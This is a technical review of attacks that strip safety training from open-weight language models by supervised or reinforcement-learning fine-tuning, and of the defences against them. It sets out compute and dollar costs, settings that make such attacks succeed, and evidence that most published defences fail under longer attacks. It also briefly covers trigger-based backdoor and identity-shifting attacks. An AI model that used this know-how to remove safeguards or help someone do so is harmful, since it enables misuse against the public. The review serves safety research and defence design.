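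In a common setup, full fine-tuning with Adam needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for two copies of the weights at different precisions, the gradients and Adam's two running averages. For 8 billion parameters that is 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on a standard H100. LoRA can keep the frozen weights at 2 bytes each, or 16 GB, and needs the full 16 bytes only for the added matrices. If these have 1% as many parameters as the model, they take another 1.3 GB. Both methods also need memory for activations, but LoRA still fits on one GPU. Researchers often compress the frozen weights to half a byte each, which reduces them to 4 GB, small enough for a gaming computer.

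This saving seems to make the attack only slightly less harmful. In TamperBench, plain harmful fine-tuning did almost as much harm with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both ways at the same learning rate, and a classifier flagged 64% of the responses after LoRA and 66% after full fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Averaged over five models, the share of responses with the top harm rating was 85% after full supervised fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA, even though LoRA trained for 200 epochs instead of 25 to 45 and needed roughly three to five times as much arithmetic. However, the study used the same learning rate for both methods, and LoRA often needs a higher one, so the gap may come from a poorly chosen learning rate and not from LoRA itself.

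### Learning from scores instead of answers

Unlike a supervised attack, a reinforcement-learning attack can train on requests alone. The model writes several answers to each request, a second model (the reward model) scores them for harmfulness, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used a method that judges each answer against the others for the same request:

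$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose the model writes four answers to a request: three refusals that score 0 and one compliant answer that scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the compliant answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each refusal has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are refusals with the same score, the model learns nothing from that request because no answer is better than the others. For a model that complies 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one compliant answer is only 4% with four attempts and 15% with 16.

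The training program has to generate and score answers because it has no target text to imitate. If the attacked model and the reward model each have $N$ parameters, each token of an answer takes about $2N$ operations to generate, $2N$ to score and $6N$ to train on. The total is $10N$ per token, compared with $6N$ for supervised training. With four answers per request, each request takes nearly seven times as much compute as one supervised example of the same length.

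In return, the attacker needs very little data. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 64 distinct requests, and 97% of its responses then got the top harm rating. With 10 requests, 89% did. Training repeated each request many times. In the 64-request run, the model wrote four answers to each request in each of 100 epochs, so it trained on 25,600 of its own answers.

Generating more answers per request sometimes helped the attack. Going from 4 to 16 answers raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 84% to 94% but left it at 97% for Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3's stronger alignment. But before any attack, Qwen3-8B gave fully harmful responses more often than Llama-3-8B did (about 5% against 2%). A simpler explanation is that Llama-3-8B's rate was already too high to rise much.

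### Harm and capability under the two methods

Feng and colleagues attacked three models with both methods. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column shows the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier flagged, and the other columns show accuracy. The last column shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, rewritten to state a malicious purpose.

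| Version of the model | Responses flagged | School maths | MMLU-Pro | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 89% | 57% | 15% |
| Supervised, lowest learning rate | 30% | 88% | 57% | 30% |
| Supervised, middle learning rate | 66% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Supervised, highest learning rate | 68% | 49% | 46% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79% | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Reinforcement learning did the most harm and kept the model's general ability almost intact. In the supervised attack, more harm came with a loss of ability, which Feng and colleagues call a strict trade-off. The trade-off was much less strict for another model, Ministral-8B. The lowest learning rate already brought its flagged share to 69%, close to the 71% at the highest rate, and its accuracy on school maths didn't fall. Reinforcement learning still produced a higher flagged share, 84%.

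The original model scored 15% in the last column, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, presumably because it refused many of the questions. Much of the rise to 65% must therefore come from fewer refusals, so the column doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model anything dangerous.

Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in harm. Averaged over five models, 96% of responses got the top harmfulness rating after reinforcement learning, compared with 85% after supervised fine-tuning. Average accuracy on three simple tasks was 82% before either attack, 79% after the supervised attack and 83% after reinforcement learning. The drop after the supervised attack came entirely from two Llama models, which lost 12 to 14 percentage points. Two Qwen models hardly changed, and a distilled DeepSeek model improved.

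Reinforcement learning may preserve ability because the model trains on its own text. On ordinary tasks, the models' predictions had a KL divergence from the original model's of 0.13 after the supervised attack and 0.02 after reinforcement learning. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers did less damage to its refusals. Rewarding harmfulness removes the refusals but changes little else in the model's behaviour.

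### Sensitivity to settings

Bad settings can also damage a model during reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold on Llama-3-8B, 97% of responses got the top harmfulness rating after 20 epochs. By epoch 100, the model had collapsed, and its harm rate and accuracy were both zero. At half that learning rate, the model stayed harmful, but its accuracy fell from 76% at epoch 20 to 55% at epoch 100.

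With supervised fine-tuning of the same model, changing the learning rate over a tenfold range made little difference to the harm rate, which stayed between 75% and 81% at the best epoch for each setting. The choice of epoch mattered a great deal. At one learning rate, the harm rate was 9% after four epochs, 81% after eight and 66% after 20. The paper's main result for this model is 84% at epoch 25, which doesn't fit the decline after epoch eight, so other conditions probably differed between the two sets of runs.

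An attacker therefore has to search in either case. The evidence doesn't show that one method needs fewer trials, and neither study reports how much its results vary with the random seed.

### Whether the comparisons used equal compute

Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at close to equal compute. Both methods ran on the same two GPUs. Reinforcement learning took 40, 50 and 55 minutes on the three models, and supervised fine-tuning took about 30, 45 and 55. Reinforcement learning outperformed supervised fine-tuning even on the third model, where the times were equal, so extra compute can't fully explain its advantage.

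Equal GPU time still doesn't mean the two attacks had equal resources. The reinforcement-learning attack relied on a reward model already trained on many safe and unsafe answers, and the GPU times don't include that training. But the supervised attack could choose from three learning rates, while reinforcement learning had only one. The amount of supervised data is also unclear because the paper gives both 4,000 and 15,000 examples, though the reported 500 steps fit the smaller number.

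In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the supervised attack used far less compute than the reinforcement-learning attack. On Llama-3-8B, the supervised run processed 1,600 examples before its best epoch. At 500 tokens per example, that would take less than two minutes of GPU time by the $6ND$ estimate. The reinforcement-learning run took about an hour and a half on four GPUs, or about six GPU-hours. More epochs wouldn't have helped the supervised attack, since its score had already peaked, but more distinct examples might have.

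The scoring may also favour reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement-learning attack trained for nearly the same thing that the test measured. The reward model used in training and the judge used in testing were different models, but both followed the same five-level description of harmfulness.

Together, the two studies give stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserves capability than that it causes more harm for the same money. The cost hardly matters for small models anyway, since six GPU-hours cost about $18 at the assumed rate.

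### Very large models

According to the news site Forkast, the weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from 2026, take up 1.4 TB. Just holding them in memory would take 18 H100s, which would cost $54 an hour at $3 per GPU-hour. Full fine-tuning would need several times as much memory.

Many very large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, so the computation needed to train them grows much less with size than the memory does. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. The $6ND$ estimate uses the smaller number, so training on 7.5 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about an hour's work for one H100. But at 2 bytes per parameter, the weights need 25 H100s. The attacker would rent most of them for their memory and would also need the skill to make them work together. A training service such as Tinker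 can supply both the memory and the skill.

Even for large models, the published costs of removing safety training are low. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used LoRA in 2023 to remove the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat for less than $200. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarizes an April 2026 report by Yong and colleagues on Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, in which $500 of fine-tuning cut the model's refusals on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The summary doesn't say how good the answers were or whether the $500 included failed trials. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that a form of jailbreak-tuning removed the refusals of DeepSeek-R1, another very large model, and preserved the quality of its responses.

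If these figures are typical, training is not the main expense. Running a model the size of K3 at $54 an hour would cost $540 for ten hours. That would be a noticeable expense for a single attacker, although a group could share it. Memory, engineering skill and the cost of continued use limit what attackers can do with very large models.

### Models that lack the knowledge

Rewarding compliance won't teach a model relevant knowledge it lacks, because an answer the model never writes can't earn a reward. A reward model that scores harmfulness may also score a convincing but wrong answer as highly as a correct one. Feng and colleagues saw extreme cases in which the attacked model learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly but people judged not dangerous.

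Teaching a model something new usually takes much more training than removing its refusals, but the compute is still affordable for a small model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 33 hours and $100 on one H100. Obtaining accurate material and recognising that it is accurate is harder, and may require the expertise that the attacker wanted from the model. Because of this difficulty, some developers filter hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

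Larger models usually contain more knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* compares safety-trained models with the same models after their safeguards are removed, and finds that the gap in compliance with harmful requests often widens with model size, especially in the Llama 3 family. An attacker with little compute can avoid the memory problem by choosing a small model, but that model will probably contain less knowledge that could be used for harm.

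## How far defences raise the required budget

Most published defences either slow harmful fine-tuning or make it damage the model, but an attacker with the weights can usually overcome them by training longer. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, the extra training costs very little. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has withstood much longer attacks, but it covers fewer kinds of misuse. Providers of fine-tuning services have better options because they control the training.

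### What counts as resistance

A defended model's resistance is the extra data, training or loss of capability that an attacker has to accept to reach a given level of harm. For training steps, it is a ratio:

$$R(h)=\frac{T_{\text{defended}}(h)}{T_{\text{undefended}}(h)}$$

$T(h)$ is the number of steps an attack needs to bring the model to harm score $h$. If the undefended model reaches 0.5 after 100 steps and the defended one after 400, the resistance at that level is 400/100 = 4. The same ratio can be calculated for the harmful count. A defence can help even when the ratio is 1. If both models reach 0.5 after 100 steps but the defended one can no longer do school maths, the attacker has gained less.

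Researchers can measure resistance only against the attacks they try. A model that stays safe through 1,000 steps of one attack may fail after 50 steps of another, so published figures tend to overstate resistance.

### Keeping refusals stable under small changes

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 defences and found that each prepares the model for a limited version of the future attack. One group tries to widen the region of weights in which refusals survive. In simplified form, these defences solve

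$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals and ordinary helpful answers, $\delta$ is a change to the model and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the defence considers, all of them small. The training program first looks for the small change that does the most damage to the model's good behaviour. It then updates the weights so that the model behaves well even with that change in place, and repeats.

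Vaccine, a defence from 2024, applies the changes to the model's activations. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) applies them to the weights and focuses on the alignment examples that the model currently handles worst. SAM-unlearning uses the same idea to stop a model from relearning something it was trained to forget. None of these methods trains the model against changes outside $\Delta$, and a long enough attack can move the weights well outside it.

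### Simulating an attack during alignment

Booster, the defence that Huang and colleagues proposed in the 2024 paper of that name, simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the progress it makes:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_h(\theta)-L_h\!\left(\theta-\epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}\right)\right]$$

As before, $L_h$ is the loss on harmful examples and $g_h$ is its gradient. The simulated step has length $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\epsilon$ is small, the expression in brackets is about $\epsilon\lVert g_h\rVert$, so Booster in effect trains the model to keep $\lVert g_h\rVert$ small.

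In a first-order estimate, halving the gradient cuts harmful progress per step to a quarter with plain gradient descent, so the attacker needs about four times as many steps. With Adam, which rescales the gradient, progress per step only halves. The benefit lasts only while the gradient stays small. Booster makes it small at the released weights, not at the weights the attacker reaches 1,000 steps later.

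TAR, another defence of this kind, simulates a longer attack (64 steps in its published recipe for refusals) and trains the model to keep refusing at points during the attack. This takes a lot of compute because every update to the defended model requires a new simulated attack.

### Making harmful training damage the model

Some defences let the attack remove refusals but try to make it ruin the model in the process. One step on harmful data changes the capability loss $L_c$, the loss on ordinary tasks, by approximately

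$$-\eta\,g_c\cdot g_h$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of $L_c$. A defence called SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions, which makes their product negative, so each step towards compliance makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Fine-tuning the model to remove this behaviour is supposed to damage its ability to follow instructions as well.

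These defences rely on the attacker needing a capable model and being unable to repair the damage easily. They must also leave the released model intact for everyone else.

### Three epochs of continued training

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) with attacks much longer than a few dozen steps. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They then used LoRA to train the defended models and undefended copies on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at each of three learning rates. The batch size was 8, so each run had 3,375 steps and 27,000 exposures.

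Harm and capability were measured at 21 points in each run, harm on 1,000 other requests with the smaller of the two StrongREJECT graders and capability on 600 multiple-choice questions. In all 72 defended runs, the model's harm score was higher at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

The comparison with the undefended models is more informative than the fact that every run got worse, since a rise of 0.022 would make little practical difference. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference by the end of the attack. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

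Results on the other models varied more. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harm score at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attacked Llama-2 was both more harmful and more capable than the released model, which is the worst outcome for a defender. With CTRAP, the attacked model lost some capability but did not collapse as the defence intended. VAA did much better on Qwen3. The harm score peaked at 0.363 and then fell, and the final model did about as well as random guessing on the capability questions, most of which have four options.

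VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure of the defences. Its harm score never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so legitimate users would get a much less capable model. Poor answers may also explain some of the low harm score.

In most defended runs, harm rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. This suggests that the resistance $R$ was usually modest, although Zloczower and colleagues plot the curves without calculating this ratio. The curves also don't show the smallest budget an attacker would need, because the learning rate was still warming up at the early measurements and would have warmed up sooner in a shorter run.

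Each run used a single random seed, and the capability questions were also used to choose the settings for four of the defences. SAM-unlearning was designed to make models forget hazardous biology, so its results here come from an adapted version. The attack used one dataset and one training objective. More varied attacks could only have worsened the results for the defences, but more careful tuning of the defences might have improved them.

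### Full-strength and weakened attacks

Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom, with the usual 40 trials per attack on TamperBench. They first tested defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the defences' developers. With CRL, which tries to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful content, the average harm score across the malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as for the undefended model. CRL did reduce the average for fine-tuning on harmless data, from 0.35 to 0.26.

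The published TAR model lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

They then applied seven defences themselves, with the default settings from the original papers, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the two post-trained models, Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune each left the average harm score within 0.04 of its undefended value. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the attacks still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70.

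Several of these defences were built for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. If the batches still held 16 examples, that is about 20 exposures to harmful examples, compared with up to 16,384 in the full-strength attack. For Booster and a second implementation of TAR, they found the strongest version of this limited attack on each undefended model, tuned the defence's settings against it, and searched again for the best attack on the tuned model.

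| Defence and model | Starting score | Score with the tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

These figures are harder to interpret than the full-strength ones, which Hossain and colleagues compare with the undefended models. The paper describes the reductions in the table as improvements from tuning, but doesn't make clear whether the starting scores come from undefended models or from models with the defence's default settings. The table shows the whole effect of the defence if the starting models were undefended, but only the effect of tuning if they already used the default settings.

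Under either reading, Booster kept Qwen3 almost entirely safe from the limited attack. The full-strength LoRA attack still brought every version, tuned or not, to at least 0.82. These defences therefore fail somewhere between about 20 exposures and several thousand, a range that includes both a careless customer and a determined attacker. Tuning also reduced the capability loss from the defence in five of six cases. With tuning, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 8 points instead of 14.

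### Why published evaluations overstate resistance

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-examined the defences TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. Zloczower and colleagues later reported that the re-examination overturned conclusions from the original evaluations by repeating the attacks with different random seeds, training software, schedules, prompt templates or data.

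According to Hossain and colleagues, a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other teams attack them. Developers have little reason to search hard for an attack that breaks their own defence, and they know which attack they designed it to resist.

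Doubling the length of an attack and checking whether it succeeds more often would catch many of these cases. Carlini and colleagues recommended this simple check in 2019, in research on image classifiers, arguing that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

### Longer simulated attacks

If defences fail because they prepare for attacks that are too short, developers could simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. It attacks the model for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps on

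$$\tfrac12 L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12 L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe responses. The model thus learns to respond safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. After 15 such rounds, training is complete. Reusing each simulated attack for many updates keeps the cost down to about 2.25 times that of ordinary safety training.

The main test was a 2,000-step full fine-tuning attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 51% of requests after ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 strengthened the defence considerably, but further increases helped less and less.

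PATCHER's advantage was smaller when four other judge models scored the responses. Success rates were 14% to 22% after ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% with PATCHER, a relative reduction of about a quarter instead of 59%. One person also labelled 650 responses and counted 137 as harmful, close to the original judge's 139. This gives some support to the original figures, but there was only one rater, whose labels differed from the judge's on many individual responses.

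PATCHER kept its advantage when the attack ran for more steps on the same dataset, but lost some of it as the number of distinct examples grew. Its advantage also shrank under some other training settings, where the attack's average success rate rose above 60%. On Llama-3-8B, the standard attack succeeded on 56% of requests in one test set, down from 91%, which is an improvement but still leaves the model far from safe.

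The paper's theory helps to explain why longer simulations help and also why they may not be enough. The defender trains with an estimate of the gradient it would need for the real attack. The relative error $\sigma$ of this estimate satisfies, roughly,

$$\sigma\le aT+b\,(T-T_{\text{sim}})$$

where $T$ is the length of the real attack and $T_{\text{sim}}$ that of the simulated one. The factors $a$ and $b$ are proportional to the learning rate and otherwise depend on the shape of the losses. A longer simulation shrinks the gap in the second term. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack even if the simulation matches it, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker trains for longer. This is only an upper limit on the error and doesn't prove that the defence fails. It also assumes small learning rates and that the simulated attack uses the same data as the real one.

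### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

Another defence is to filter the pretraining data, which removes information the attacker needs and leaves the model's refusals unchanged. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology. One version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining data. Another version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to review such documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

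O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps, to teach them what they had missed. The models still knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered model. The researchers conclude that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best defences applied after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful content.

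The 10,000 steps aren't comparable with the 3,375 in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues, because the longer attack had to teach the model facts, while the shorter one only had to remove refusals. Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded group could achieve.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out, though, that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool may not need the model much.

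Filtering works only where harm depends on specialised knowledge. Any fluent model can write threats or a fraudulent email, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent these harms. The study also used proxy questions for dangerous material to measure factual knowledge, not whether a model could help with an actual weapon.

### Whether a fixed defence must fail

These results suggest a general argument against defences for open-weight models:

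1. A developer has to choose a defence before release and can't change the copies that people download.
2. The developer can prepare a model only for a limited range of attacks.
3. An attacker sees the released weights first and then decides how much data and training to use.
4. For any such defence, some affordable budget outside that range makes the model harmful and leaves it capable.

It follows that every fixed defence fails against an attacker with that budget. Zloczower and colleagues argue only that a durable defence has to hold at larger budgets than its developer used to build and test it, and they don't claim that this is impossible.

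The claims about timing describe what releasing weights means. Developers can simulate only some attacks, but a defence may also work against attacks it wasn't trained on. PATCHER trained on 300-step attacks and still reduced the harm from a 2,000-step attack. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a budget within an attacker's reach is always enough to overcome the defence.

The word "affordable" makes that claim an empirical one about prices. Without it, the claim would be trivially true, because an attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model from scratch. The 72 runs are good evidence for the claim for the six tested defences and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. VAA on Zephyr is a possible counterexample, though a longer attack might have succeeded.

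Delaying an attack is useful if it raises the cost enough. A run of 27,000 exposures costs about 80 cents under the earlier assumptions about example length and GPU prices. A defence that made it 100 times more expensive would raise the cost to about $80, which would deter almost nobody. For a very large model, where one published attack cost $500, the same factor would raise the cost to $50,000, which would exclude many individuals. A small group could still pay this once and share the result.

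An attacker won't spend $50,000 fine-tuning a defended model if an equally capable undefended one is free to download. A defence is therefore most valuable on a model that is well ahead of undefended alternatives, and it loses value as they catch up. Until then, the delay it causes could give other people time to prepare for misuse.

In principle, capability loss is a better answer to the argument, because more training may make the model less useful to the attacker. The VAA run on Qwen3 shows that this can happen. But nobody tested whether further training could restore the lost capability, and the defences with the clearest effects often damaged the model before release.

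Knowledge that filtering has kept out of a model is harder to restore with compute alone, because the attacker also needs accurate material to train on. Enough of the right data would presumably still teach the model what it lacks, but the required budget is much larger, and much of it is expertise rather than GPU time.

### What the provider of a fine-tuning service can do

A provider that keeps the weights sets the attacker's budget. The first-order estimate of harmful progress is $\eta Tc$, where $c$ depends on the data. If the provider limits both the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $T$, the customer can increase the harm only through the data, which the provider can screen. The limits need to cover all of a customer's jobs on the same model, or the customer could continue training in a second job. They also need to allow enough training for legitimate customers with difficult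 tasks.

Booster scored 0.07 on Qwen3 against an attack with few training steps and little harmful data. A provider can enforce such limits but the developer of an open-weight model can't, so a defence that is nearly useless for open weights may be good enough for a provider.

The provider can also change the training objective. *Antibody*, for instance, first aligns the model against one simulated harmful step. Then, during the customer's fine-tuning, it weights the training examples to reduce the influence of harmful ones. Zloczower and colleagues leave the second stage out of their review because an attacker who has the model's weights would skip it.

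Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the objective for each batch:

$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta=0.1+0.8\,s$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original aligned model. The risk score $s$, between 0 and 1, comes from either a simple classifier applied to the model's activations before it answers or a judge model applied to its answers. $\beta$ is 0.1 for a batch that looks harmless, so the model mostly learns the task, and 0.9 for one that looks dangerous, so the model mostly stays as it was.

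Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on Alpaca data mixed with 1% to 9% harmful examples. The table gives the average share of 300 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. The fixed constraint limits changes to the model equally for every batch.

| Harmful ratio | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
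| 3% | 84% | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 82% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| 7% | 84% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| 9% | 83% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning already caused close to its maximum harm at a ratio of 1%, so this range can't show how harm grows with the ratio. Either constraint removed most of the damage. The adaptive constraint reduced usefulness only slightly, with an average win rate of 0.69 on ordinary instructions, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also stayed effective when Goel and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 on one model, while the fixed constraint became much less effective at high rates.

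Its advantage over the fixed constraint in the table needs independent confirmation. In 15 of the 25 pairs of results behind those averages, the two methods differ by exactly 4.00 percentage points, which would be very surprising if each figure had been measured separately.

On purely harmful data, adjusting the constraint made almost no difference. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.9 gave success rates of 9.3% and 6.7% on two models, and the adaptive version gave 9.1% and 6.7%. This is expected because every batch looks dangerous, so $\beta$ stays near its maximum. The adaptive version is useful for mixed data, where a provider wants the model to learn from most of the examples but doesn't know which are harmful.

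The adaptive constraint also worked against a trigger attack, in which a provider's tests could easily miss the hidden trigger. With the trigger present, four of the five models complied with 90% to 95% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and with 4% to 18% under the adaptive constraint. It was less effective against the identity-shifting attack, where the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 3% before training, 23% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16% with the adaptive constraint. The examples in that attack aren't explicitly harmful, so the risk score probably stayed too low to constrain the model enough.
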